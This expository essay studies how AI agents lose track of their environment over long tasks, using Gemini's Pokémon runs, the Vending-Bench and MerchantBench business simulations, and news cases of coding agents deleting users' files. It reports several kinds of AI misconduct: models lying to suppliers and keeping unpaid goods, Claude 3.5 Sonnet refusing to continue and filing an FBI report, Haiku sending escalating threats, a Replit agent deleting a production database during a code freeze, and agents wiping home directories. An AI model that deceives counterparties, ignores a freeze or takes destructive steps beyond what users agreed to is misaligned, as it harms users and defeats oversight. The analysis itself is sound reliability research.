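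The latest mention of a fact is not always current. The latest total for the snack packs is 20, which is out of date, and the latest number of annotators could be a remark about last year. A question can also repeat an outdated fact. The user with the $1,517 bonus asks whether to put it into the retirement account "like last time", so the most recent message refers to the wrong account.

A later value should replace an earlier one only if it is about the same thing and the speaker means to change it. The rules in the second experiment work roughly this way. They also require the model to recalculate derived values and to give standing rules priority over past decisions, so the bonus rule outweighs what the user did last time. A fact remains valid until something replaces it or it expires.

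Sometimes a change makes an old value doubtful without determining a new one. If the manager had never explained how she arrived at five supervisors, the drop to 24 annotators would give the agent reason to doubt that number but no way to replace it. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) proposes marking such facts as uncertain. The other statuses are current, stale, historical and in need of recalculation, and the agent may assert only current facts. An uncertain fact stays available, but the agent must say that it may no longer hold.

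Discarding facts that are still true is especially harmful when every earlier fact matters. In *AgentLongBench*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a guessing game in which each reply narrows down a hidden item and remains true until the end. They added four memory and retrieval systems to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but the model did better without them at most context lengths, probably because summaries and searches leave out some of the clues. An agent's standing instructions are similar, since an old restriction may apply until the task ends.

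### False beliefs in Pokémon

The figure of five supervisors was correct when the manager gave it, but an agent can also record something that was never true. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes several cases of this from *Gemini Plays Pokémon*, a public stream that independent developer Joel Zhang started in March 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*, an adventure game that takes many hours to finish.

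At one point a thirsty guard blocks the way, and the player has to bring him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes of the game, he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in *Blue*. Gemini's training data apparently included information about the remakes, and Gemini spent many hours looking for the Tea.

Ordinary play did little to correct this belief. Failing to find the Tea in one building didn't show that it wasn't in another, and the guard would have refused to move whether he wanted Tea or a drink from the machine.

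False beliefs could also persist in several parts of the harness. Every 100 turns it replaced the action history with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it condensed the summaries again. Gemini kept a separate list of goals. The report calls it "context poisoning" when misinformation about the game has entered many parts of this record, and says this could take a very long time to undo. For example, the agent might correct a summary but keep looking for the Tea because finding it was still on the list of goals. In other cases Gemini walked in and out of a house hoping a guard would move, or deliberately let its whole team faint so that the game would return it to the nearest Pokémon Center, at the cost of half its money.

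Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the first one's play and tried to point out false beliefs. But it read the same context as the first, and the report says it sometimes contributed to the fixations. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot check had the same weakness. The map was more reliable because the harness recorded each explored tile from the game's memory.

For a second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as if it were completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about items and events. According to the report, this seems to have prevented several false beliefs carried over from other versions of the game, but it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge at a few critical points. Gemini finished the first run in 813 hours and the second in 406.5. The difference can't be attributed to the prompt alone, because the second run also used a newer version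 of the model and a finished harness that Zhang had still been developing during the first.

Later models have done much better. Zhang raced Gemini 2.5 Pro against Gemini 3 Pro in *Pokémon Crystal* (*Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*). Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and defeated the hidden final boss, while 2.5 Pro had won only four, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*. But progress through a game doesn't show how many false beliefs a model held while playing. Comparisons between separate projects are even harder to interpret. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) point out in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that such projects have used different games, harnesses and measures of success, so it is unclear how much of a result is due to the model.

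In the early runs a person revised the harness, but by *Crystal* the model revised it itself, according to a summary by one of the researchers, milkkarten (2026), in *Continual Harness*. Continual Harness builds on this approach with a component called the refiner, which edits the agent's prompt, skills and memory at regular intervals during play. *Prime Agent* (2026) includes a version that can update or delete individual entries, keeps a record of where they came from and can restore earlier versions. This would make it easier to remove the Tea from every part of the record once something raised the suspicion that it didn't exist. The approach needs a capable model. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, stalled below 20% progress with Continual Harness.

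Agents still form false beliefs about the game. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) describes an agent that got stuck because its long-term memory failed and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon when it already had one. This mistake should be easier to correct than the belief in the Tea, because the agent could discover it by checking its current team. The harness in Karten and colleagues' competition includes the team's composition in the agent's regular input, so the agent sees the evidence without first having to suspect a mistake.

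## Running a simulated shop for a year

Unlike an agent playing *Pokémon*, which can check its current team at any time, an agent running a business often has to wait for evidence, because goods arrive days after it orders them and refunds come later still. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could run a single vending machine for months of simulated time. Each part of the job was kept simple so that the test would measure how well models handle long tasks rather than difficult ones.

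### The machine and the storeroom

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine, which has 12 slots. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders from them by e-mail. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later, and the agent gets an e-mail when they arrive. It then tells a helper, a second AI agent that stands in for a person on site, to stock the machine, set prices or collect the cash. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

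The agent's context holds only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, the agent has a scratchpad, a store of named values and a searchable database. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or about 25 million tokens, but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Nine models each ran the simulation five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini $907, while one person who worked at the task for five hours made $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that derailed. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these failure rates are out of date.

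### An order that had not arrived

Most of the derailed runs began when the agent assumed that goods were in the storeroom on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation. Deliveries could come later in the day, so when the agent told its helper to stock the machine, the helper reported an error. The agent could have waited for the arrival e-mail or checked the storeroom again that evening. A day's delay would have cost it $2 and a few sales.

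Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent believed its goods had arrived when they were still on their way, so when it tried to stock the machine and failed, it concluded that the system was broken. It looked for emergency contacts and wrote to a support team that didn't exist. It also believed that ten days without sales would end the run, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee. As its imagined deadline approached, it announced that it was closing the business.

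The agent had no way to close the business, so the daily fee continued. The continued charges were evidence that its record was wrong, but the agent took them for theft and reported a financial crime to the FBI. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476. When it was reminded again to continue, it insisted that the business was dead. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* had explained away a missing buoy in much the same way.

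Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked the storeroom only once, before the goods came. The result was correct then but soon went out of date, and Haiku kept acting as if the supplier had cheated it. It sent the supplier daily demands, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, while the fee used up its money.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also misjudged a delivery, and later wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money. It could have checked its balance with one tool call. In o3-mini's worst run, the same delivery mistake led to a different kind of failure, in which the model began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them. For about 1,300 messages it could neither act nor observe anything, so even a perfect record of its orders would not have helped by then.

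In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after declaring at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread an e-mail and noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to stock the machine. It worked out that the goods had arrived in the meantime, had its helper restock the machine and made some sales.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its 30,000-token context filled up. Sonnet stopped 51 days after its context was full, Haiku 24 days before and Gemini 2.0 Pro 86 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. They conclude that growing input can't fully explain the decline.

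The low correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped after 25 days although its context took 111 days to fill. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Neither figure deserves much weight, since each is based on only a few averages, which can't show whether a particular run failed when its context filled up.

Haiku's sales typically stopped before any text had dropped out of its context, so losing old messages can't explain a typical Haiku failure. But a context can hurt performance before it is full. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini contexts of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, it did worse with larger contexts. Haiku's escalating threats also look like self-conditioning, in which a model's own mistakes make further ones more likely, although nobody has tested this.

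The dates also don't show that lost text is harmless. Once the context is full, every new message pushes out an old one, so a failure 51 days later could still come from a fact lost the day before the failure. This comparison therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits.

The memory tools did little to fill the gap. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day to its scratchpad, with sales, stock and a comment on how the day had gone, but never read the summaries. Writing them may have helped it reason, but it couldn't use them to correct its record without reading them.

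### Higher scores in the second version

*Vending-Bench 2* is the current version of the test, made by Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded. The starting money and the fee are the same, but a run now covers a full year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to swap one offer for another. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. Agents have better tools for notes and reminders, and are scored on their bank balance at the end of the year.

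The table combines the leaderboard with two later reports. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the September models. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' November results.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
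| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

The last column uses Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, as cited by Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than measuring how much a person made in the simulation.

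The leaderboard gives averages over five runs, but its error margins can be used to check whether any single run ended with nothing. One such run in five would make the standard deviation at least half the average, and the standard error at least a quarter of it. In September, the margins of the top ten models were between 5% and 19% of their averages. These margins are too small for any of the ten to have had a run that ended near zero, as Sonnet's sales did in 2025, whichever of the two measures Andon Labs uses. A run that stalled halfway through the year could still be hidden in some of the averages. Andon Labs also reports that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the first version every model's activity declined.

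Some runs still fail on other benchmarks. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models each run an online shop for a simulated year, five times, and four of them went bankrupt in some of their runs. GPT-5.5, which ranked ninth on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard in September, went bankrupt in two runs, as early as day 17, before it had received any revenue. An agent that goes bankrupt that early may have lost track of its spending or knowingly taken the risk.

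State errors are common even in runs that go well. Andon Labs says models "misremember prices all the time", so it has to allow for this when it looks for dishonesty. It counts a false price in an e-mail as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged these amounts. Its record of the prices was accurate, so a false statement does not by itself show that a model's record is wrong.

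### Following orders in MerchantBench

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop in which hundreds or thousands of orders pass through several stages over 365 simulated days, whereas a vending machine involves only a few orders at a time. The simulation is based on 98,843 products from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The agent has 26 tools, acts every 12 hours and can offer up to 50 products at once. It starts with RMB 2,000 in cash and a deposit of RMB 1,000.

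The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop immediately buys it from a supplier, who ships it. The customer's money arrives up to a week after delivery. The simulator determines at the start whether an order will end in a refund or a bad review, but the agent finds out only when it happens.

Eight models each made three runs in each of two harnesses, for a total of 48 runs. The simpler harness, ReAct, offers only the 26 tools, while Hermes adds code execution, planning, memory and reusable instructions. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes did best, with average final assets of RMB 59,460. Three people with no e-commerce experience averaged RMB 217,610, so the best combination reached 27.3% of the human average.

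The agents didn't have to remember their orders, because they received a summary of recent changes every 12 hours and had four tools for listing open orders, seeing what had changed, searching past orders and reading the full history of one. But they could still fail to connect a refund to the product that had caused it several days earlier. In runs that Shi and colleagues describe as representative, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad outcomes to a product and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to observe it for longer, a choice an agent can make even with an accurate record. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds. It may have missed the connection, or noticed it and done nothing. The human participants went further than any of these models by looking for a similar product to keep the customers who had wanted the first one.

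The clearest state error in the paper involves the simulation's end date. On day 282, with 83 days left, one run of Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes recalled that the simulation would end on day 285 and stopped filling empty places in its shop. It detected the mistake only after day 285 had passed and the shop was still open.

Two other failures look similar but have different causes. Claude Opus 4.8 came to believe that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, although demand for each product was independent. The shop's range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. This error was about how the simulated market works, and Opus could have made it even with an accurate record of what it was selling. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and it took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. That was a bad forecast, and it may or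 may not have been based on wrong figures.

### Why low profit is weak evidence of drift

Shi and colleagues also ran a simple program that checks the shop every day, removes products that don't sell or have supply problems, and replaces them with others from the daily market report. The program's record of its listings is always correct, and it can't stop working in the autumn, yet it finished with only RMB 24,480, about 11% of the human result. Ten of the 16 combinations of model and harness did better. An accurate, up-to-date record is not enough to make much money in this shop.

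The gap between people and the best agent doesn't look like a tracking problem either. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes and the human participants both kept about 49 products on offer, and their average sale was similar, at RMB 61 for the agent and RMB 64 for the people. The agent made more profit per order, about RMB 29 compared with 23, but the people received 9,442 orders on average and the agent 1,929. The people seem to have chosen products that more customers wanted, and they accepted lower margins. Poor tracking might have contributed to the agent's choices, for instance if it lost track of what had sold well, but these totals can't show whether it did.

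The same caveat applies to the vending machine. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 paid 40% more for the same goods because it bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also correctly suspected that it was in a test, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. 新智元 also lists poor memory, but the final balance doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from it. Andon Labs reportedly considers the model's caution only part of the explanation.

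Honesty can also lower the score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and earned less. GPT-6 Sol, near the top of the table, lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that when three models ran real businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89.

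High profit doesn't prove accurate tracking either. In MerchantBench, the run that got the end date wrong used the combination with the highest average earnings. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, multiplying its starting money by about 14, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud.

### What a better log would contain

Most of the other published measures have the same weakness as profit. Sales can stop because an agent has lost track of its stock or because it has priced its goods too high. MerchantBench's activity score measures how often the agent used any tool during the worst 30-day period of each run. An agent can score badly because it has given up, and the simple program scores 100%. The share of orders that go wrong depends largely on which products the agent chose.

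Comparing single statements with the simulator comes much closer to measuring drift. The balance at the time shows that Gemini 1.5 Pro's claim about its last few dollars was false. Attempts to stock goods that haven't arrived would be easy to count automatically, though an agent might sometimes try this without believing the goods had arrived. Andon Labs' rule for lies already requires someone to check what was in the model's context when it wrote a false price. A study of drift would count the cases that this rule excludes as honest mistakes.

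The simulators already hold the true state, so a better log would need little more than a record of what the agent believes. Each simulated morning, the experimenters could copy the agent and ask the copy for its cash balance, the orders still on their way, the stock in the storeroom, the prices it has agreed and the final day of the run. They would question a copy because the questions might prompt the agent itself to check. A program could then score each answer and record when an error began, how long it lasted and whether any action depended on it. It could also record whether the correct fact was still in the context, to separate facts the agent had lost from facts it had misread. To measure how much the errors reduce profits, the experimenters could give the agent the correct answers every morning in half the runs and compare the results.

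## Files deleted by agents

When an agent loses files on a person's laptop, investigators have only the commands it ran, the user's account and the agent's explanation. They don't have a log of the true state at every step, which a simulator can provide. In the best-known case, both the user and the agent seem to have been wrong about what happened to the files.

### The folder that Gemini couldn't find

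In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a folder called `anuraag_xyz project`. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises his account. Gemini correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder it was inside, and offered to create the new folder and move the files there instead. A discussion of the case on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, includes the main commands, and the website frontpage has a copy. In the commands, `..` means the folder one level up.

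| Action | What Gemini recorded | What it could see on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The new folder exists | It didn't look |
| `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The files are in the new folder | The loose files had left the old folder, but its subfolders remained |
| Separate moves for the subfolders | The subfolders are in the new folder too | The old folder was empty |
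| Attempt to move everything back | The files are lost | It couldn't find the new folder |

Gemini told Gupta that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically" and that the loss was irreversible. Gupta's published analysis attributed the loss to a failed `mkdir` command, which Gemini had not detected. Windows then supposedly gave each file the missing folder's name, so each file overwrote the previous one until only one remained. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats this explanation, and the OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated summary, also lists irreversible data loss.

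This is probably not what happened. Gupta noted that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI, and the documentation doesn't support it. In Command Prompt, moving several files at once to a folder that doesn't exist causes an error, according to cmd.konomi.app's *Move to a Different Directory*. In PowerShell, a newer Windows shell, the first file takes the missing folder's name and the command then stops with an error, according to Microsoft's *Move-Item*. Gemini could have overwritten the files if it had moved them one at a time from a batch script, where Microsoft says that `move` overwrites without prompting. But that would have left one file named `anuraag_xyz project` next to the old folder, and a commenter on frontpage noticed that the output showed no such file.

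Another commenter quotes a later reply by Gupta on GitHub, in which he says he found the files in the root of his C: drive after a deeper search. He apologised for the alarm and said that Gemini's replies, and the later analysis by Gemini and Claude, had misled him. The quotation is second-hand, but it fits the evidence better than the overwriting explanation. All the loose files were gone from the old folder, and neither kind of failed move would have removed them. It remains unclear how they ended up in the root of the drive.

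If the reply is genuine, Gemini deleted nothing but made two state errors. It was wrong about where the files had gone, and then wrong that they no longer existed. It reached the second conclusion by rereading its own commands, without searching the disk. It mentioned that it wasn't allowed to search outside the project folder, so it had no basis for calling the loss irreversible.

According to WinBuzzer, Gupta thinks Gemini should have checked that the folder existed after running `mkdir`. If `mkdir` had failed, listing the new folder would have stopped the agent before it moved anything. But if `mkdir` had created the folder somewhere unexpected, listing `..\anuraag_xyz project` would have found it there and missed the error. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot had the same problem when it compared two positions that shared one error. Gemini could have caught the problem in either case by printing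 the folder's full path, starting with the drive letter, and comparing it with the location Gupta wanted.

Sometimes the harness gives the agent a false location. In *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, reiz_fizz reported such a bug in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When the agent asked to run a command in one project, Cursor would run it in another but display the requested project's name. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and wrote that the agent had no way to detect it. However, the agent could have detected it by running `pwd`, which prints the shell's current folder. As one workaround, reiz_fizz began every call with that command.

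### False beliefs and badly written commands

Three deletions made the news in the second half of 2026. One way to classify them is to ask whether the agent would have acted differently if someone had shown it the true state just before it ran the command that deleted the files. If so, it had a false belief. If it had the state right but wrote the command badly, it made an ordinary slip. A deletion counts as an accumulated error only if several earlier errors added up to cause it, as hours of sideways current gradually carried the *Royal Majesty* off course.

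Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports the August case, based on a Reddit post. A developer had asked Claude for a backup. Claude concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf` to remove it, but the folder it named was the developer's home directory. The article suggests that Claude mistook the home directory for a temporary backup because the path looked unfamiliar. Claude was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where the path starts with `/c/Users/` instead of `C:\Users\`.

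On that reading, Claude acted once on one false belief. Claude's own explanation, "Sorry, typo", would make it a slip. That is also possible, because leaving off the last part of the backup's path would produce exactly this command if the backup was in a folder inside the home directory. The false belief seems somewhat more likely, but a Reddit post and a two-word apology aren't enough evidence to be sure.

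The September case is easier to classify. A developer claimed in a Reddit post, which has since disappeared, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data. It completed most of its jobs, but one was to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, so the deletion followed them into the live project.

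One false belief seems to have caused all the deletions. The agent was deleting about 468 files a second, too fast for a language model to decide on each one, so at most a few commands must have deleted them all. The agent may never have considered whether the folders were junctions. If so, its record contained no false statement about them, and the error was an unstated assumption that everything inside the testing environment belonged to the agent. Nothing suggests that the jobs it had already finished contributed to the error, even though this was the longest of the three tasks.

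In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. In its apology, Claude blamed its own carelessness, which could mean either a badly written command or a failure to check which files it was replacing, so the apology isn't enough to classify the case.

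Two bug reports on Cursor's forum describe clearer slips. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, an agent tried to delete one temporary folder. According to the user, Windows misread the quotation marks in the command and started deleting from the root of the drive, with about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the agent had moved a project to another drive and tried to remove the empty folder left behind, but another quoting error directed the command at the whole C: drive. The agent was right that the folder was empty, so listing its contents first would not have prevented the deletion.

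A smaller case from the discussion on frontpage involves an agent's record of its own progress. A developer had Claude work through a to-do list, and it started on an item already marked as done. It found finished files in the folder and deleted them to make room for new ones. When the developer asked why, Claude said it had thought the task was still open, although both the list and the files indicated that the work was done. The developer saved a copy of the project before every prompt, so the deletion did little harm.

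### Rules the agent no longer has

An agent can also know exactly what a file is but be wrong about whether it has permission to delete it. The folder agent had this problem after compaction removed its restriction on `contracts`, but it is hard to document that a real deletion had the same cause.

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr, a company founded by Jason Lemkin. According to the AI Incident Database, this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent may have lost the instruction not to make changes, kept it but failed to see that the command would violate it, or given it too little weight. The deletion alone doesn't show which of these happened, so it doesn't count as a documented case of a lost instruction.

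The full log would be better evidence that losing the user's rule caused the deletion. It would need to show the rule before a compaction, a summary without it, and a deletion made before the agent saw the rule again. Even then, the agent might still have deleted the files if the summary had included the rule. Researchers could test this by restarting the agent many times from just before the deletion, with the rule restored in half the runs. If the agent deleted the files much less often in those runs, the missing rule would be the likely cause.

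An agent's own account of its mistake is much weaker evidence. One programmer in the discussion on frontpage argued that asking a model why it did something only makes it imitate a person explaining a mistake. Another replied that the model can still reread a long context faster than a person can, and may notice that a command failed or that its output was cut short. The explanation can therefore be a useful lead, but someone has to check it. Gemini's explanation was detailed and sounded remorseful, but it was probably wrong about the files.

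An agent's admission that it forgot a rule is also unreliable evidence that it did. A user who discovers a deletion usually complains by repeating the rule, which puts it back into the agent's context. The agent can then see that it broke the rule and apologise for forgetting it, whether or not it had forgotten.

### How a false record makes an authorised agent unsafe

These cases suggest an argument that state errors can make an agent unsafe to leave unsupervised, even if it is trying to do what the user wants. The argument has four premises.

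People give permission for a situation as they understand it. A user who lets an agent remove temporary backups hasn't agreed to lose a home directory. Asking for approval at each step doesn't fully solve this, because the agent writes the request from its tracked state. If the agent has mistaken other files for a misplaced backup and asks "May I delete the misplaced backup?", the user will probably say yes without knowing what the command will delete.

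The agent's record sometimes differs from the real situation. This premise has the most support, from both experiments and the September deletion, in which the agent didn't know that some of its folders led into the live project.

An agent's individual steps can look valid even when its tracked world state is wrong. In simulated tasks, Song and Cai measured this as a gap between local validity and fidelity. In the September case, clearing out an old testing environment is a normal way to start rebuilding it. The August case is a weaker example, because a simple program could flag `rm -rf` on a home directory as dangerous without knowing what the agent believed.

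Some steps can't be undone. An agent that reads the wrong file can read another, but the September deletion also destroyed the project's stored history. A payment to the wrong person or an e-mail to the wrong client can be harder to reverse than a deletion, since a copy of a deleted file may exist elsewhere. Gupta apparently found his files, Baude recovered his, and WinBuzzer reports that Lemkin eventually got his data back.

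Together, these premises imply that an agent can cause lasting harm that nobody agreed to while using only the permissions it was given. They don't imply that this happens often. Whether a particular agent is too risky to leave unsupervised also depends on how often its record is wrong when it takes an irreversible step, how much damage that step can do, and whether a supervisor would catch the error.

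### Were these tasks too short to show drift?

Most of these tasks, such as renumbering pages, were too short to count as long-horizon. Gupta's files disappeared within a handful of commands. None of the cases shows many small errors growing into a large one, so they are not evidence of the kind of drift that carried the *Royal Majesty* off course. They do suggest that a single false belief can cause data loss if the agent's next step is destructive.

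Longer tasks can still be more dangerous because a false entry has more opportunities to cause harm. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 2% chance of being irreversible and relying on a particular false entry. If the steps are independent, an entry that lasts five steps leads to harm about 10% of the time, and one that lasts 150 steps about 95% of the time. In the short tasks reported in the news, either the agent was unlucky to act destructively so soon after its mistake, or the task called for a destructive step from the start.

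### Backups and permissions

Backups are probably the best first protection against deleted files. They work whether the agent had a false belief or mistyped a path, whereas a more accurate record wouldn't have prevented the quoting errors in Cursor. According to Slashdot, Google's coding platform Antigravity deleted files in late 2025 that a user named Tassos couldn't recover, but he had already backed up most of them on another drive.

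However, a backup has to be out of the agent's reach. The September project used Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, but the deletion also damaged Git's database. Reddit users reasonably criticised the developer for having no remote copy. The August case is more awkward because the user lost the files while trying to back them up. Backing up a mailbox also doesn't retract a message the agent has already sent.

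Permissions can prevent some of the damage. Claude Code lets users specify which actions need their approval, but Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let the agent make more decisions by itself, partly to save time. This is more tempting when the agent is usually reliable.

Restrictions also need to cover the right actions. If Gemini described its limits correctly, it could take the risky step of moving Gupta's files out of the project folder but couldn't look outside the folder afterwards, even though looking there would have corrected its mistake. Letting an agent read more widely than it can write would often be safer, unless the files are confidential.

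Evidence that agents can be wrong about what they are deleting strengthens the case for backups and restricted permissions. These measures limit the damage but don't correct the agent's false record of its environment, so it may continue with the wrong task within its permissions. Checking the target before an irreversible action can catch some of these errors before they cause damage.

### No rate from news reports

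News reports can't show how often agents delete the wrong files, because nobody knows how many deletions agents carried out correctly over the same period. A story about an agent wiping a home directory is also much more likely to spread than one about an agent tidying a folder. Several of the reports depend on a single anonymous post. Even if every report is accurate, the proportion of deletions that go wrong could be very low.

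Counting entries in an incident database wouldn't solve this. Both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would count the Gemini case as a loss, although Gupta apparently found the files. Corrections seem to spread less widely than the original stories. Databases can also miss errors that nobody notices. An agent affected by the bug that reiz_fizz reported could leave files in the wrong project for months, and a user who hadn't noticed them would have no reason to tell a journalist.

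A company that runs coding agents could estimate the rate from its own logs. Before each deletion, the harness could save a list of what the target contained and ask a copy of the agent to describe what it expected to find there. Reviewers could compare the list with the description for a random sample of deletions. They would count a deletion as a slip if the command hit a different target from the one the agent had described, and as a state error if the target's contents differed from the description. The sample would have to be large if such errors are rare. If none appeared in 3,000 randomly chosen deletions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level.

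## Designs that check the record against the world

Removing a false entry from the agent's record requires checking the record against the world, because backups and permissions leave the entry in place. Researchers have begun to build such checks into the harness. The benefit of these checks depends on how often errors enter the record and how soon they are corrected.

### Error and repair for one fact

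The repair model for a running total also applies to a single entry, such as the folder an invoice is in. With an error rate of $e$ per step and a repair rate of $r$, the entry is wrong $e/(e+r)$ of the time in the long run. If it starts out correct, the probability that it is wrong after $t$ steps is

$$w_t = \frac{e}{e+r}\left[1-(1-e-r)^t\right].$$

If the error rate $e$ is 0.002, the entry has about a 63% probability of being wrong after 500 steps without repair. With a repair rate of 0.05, that probability levels off near 4%, and most of the rise happens within 50 steps. Halving the error rate or doubling the repair rate would lower that level to about 2%, because it depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

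Even at 4%, about 12 entries would be wrong at any given moment if each of the 300 files had an entry like this one.

Repair also has to come in time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) add a per-step probability $b$ that a wrong state causes irreversible failure. If $r$ is the repair rate, the probability that a wrong entry is repaired before it does lasting harm is $r/(r+b)$. In their invented example, errors enter at 3% per step and $b$ is 5%. Raising the repair rate from zero to 25% increases the chance of completing 100 steps without irreversible failure from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

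### What a perfect record is worth

In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain from an error-free record. They built three small games and added a correct summary of the current state to the agent's input at every turn. In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list by position until the list matches a target, and each deletion shifts the positions of the items after it. In TreeWorld, it searches a tree for a value, requesting one node's children at a time. In GridWorld, it crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding holes. Most tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

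The correct summary helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it hasn't explored. It made little difference in GridWorld, probably because each move changes the agent's position in a simple way. A hint about the next step helped more there. In ListWorld the summary helped, but the largest gain came from also deleting the old history. A correct record may help less when the agent still has to read that history. But deleting it hurt performance in GridWorld and, on average, for the two larger models.

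Larger models gained more from the correct summary than smaller ones, so better models don't necessarily make tracking less important. But the largest Qwen3 model tested is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Even with a perfect record, the agents weren't reliable. In ListWorld a wrong deletion is final, so learning the true state one step later doesn't help.

### Checking beliefs against the evidence

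Real harnesses have no program that can report the true state, so they have to estimate it. Luo and colleagues propose a framework, Progression of States, in which the agent writes out its belief as a list of objects, their conditions and the relations between them, each with a source and a confidence level. The agent also lists what it still has to find out and what it still has to do, and picks one of these items to work on.

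After each action, the agent drafts an update to its record. The Belief Sentinel, a second call to the same model, checks the draft for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for conflicts with the evidence gathered so far. The agent then revises the draft and saves it. This check could catch the folder agent's misread count of 130 reports, because the tool's output mentioned the missing lines, but not the colleague's five new documents, which don't appear in the evidence.

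The framework also looks for "belief trapping", in which an agent keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. It computes a health score over a window of recent steps:

$$H = 1 - \max_X\left[P_X \max(S, R)\right].$$

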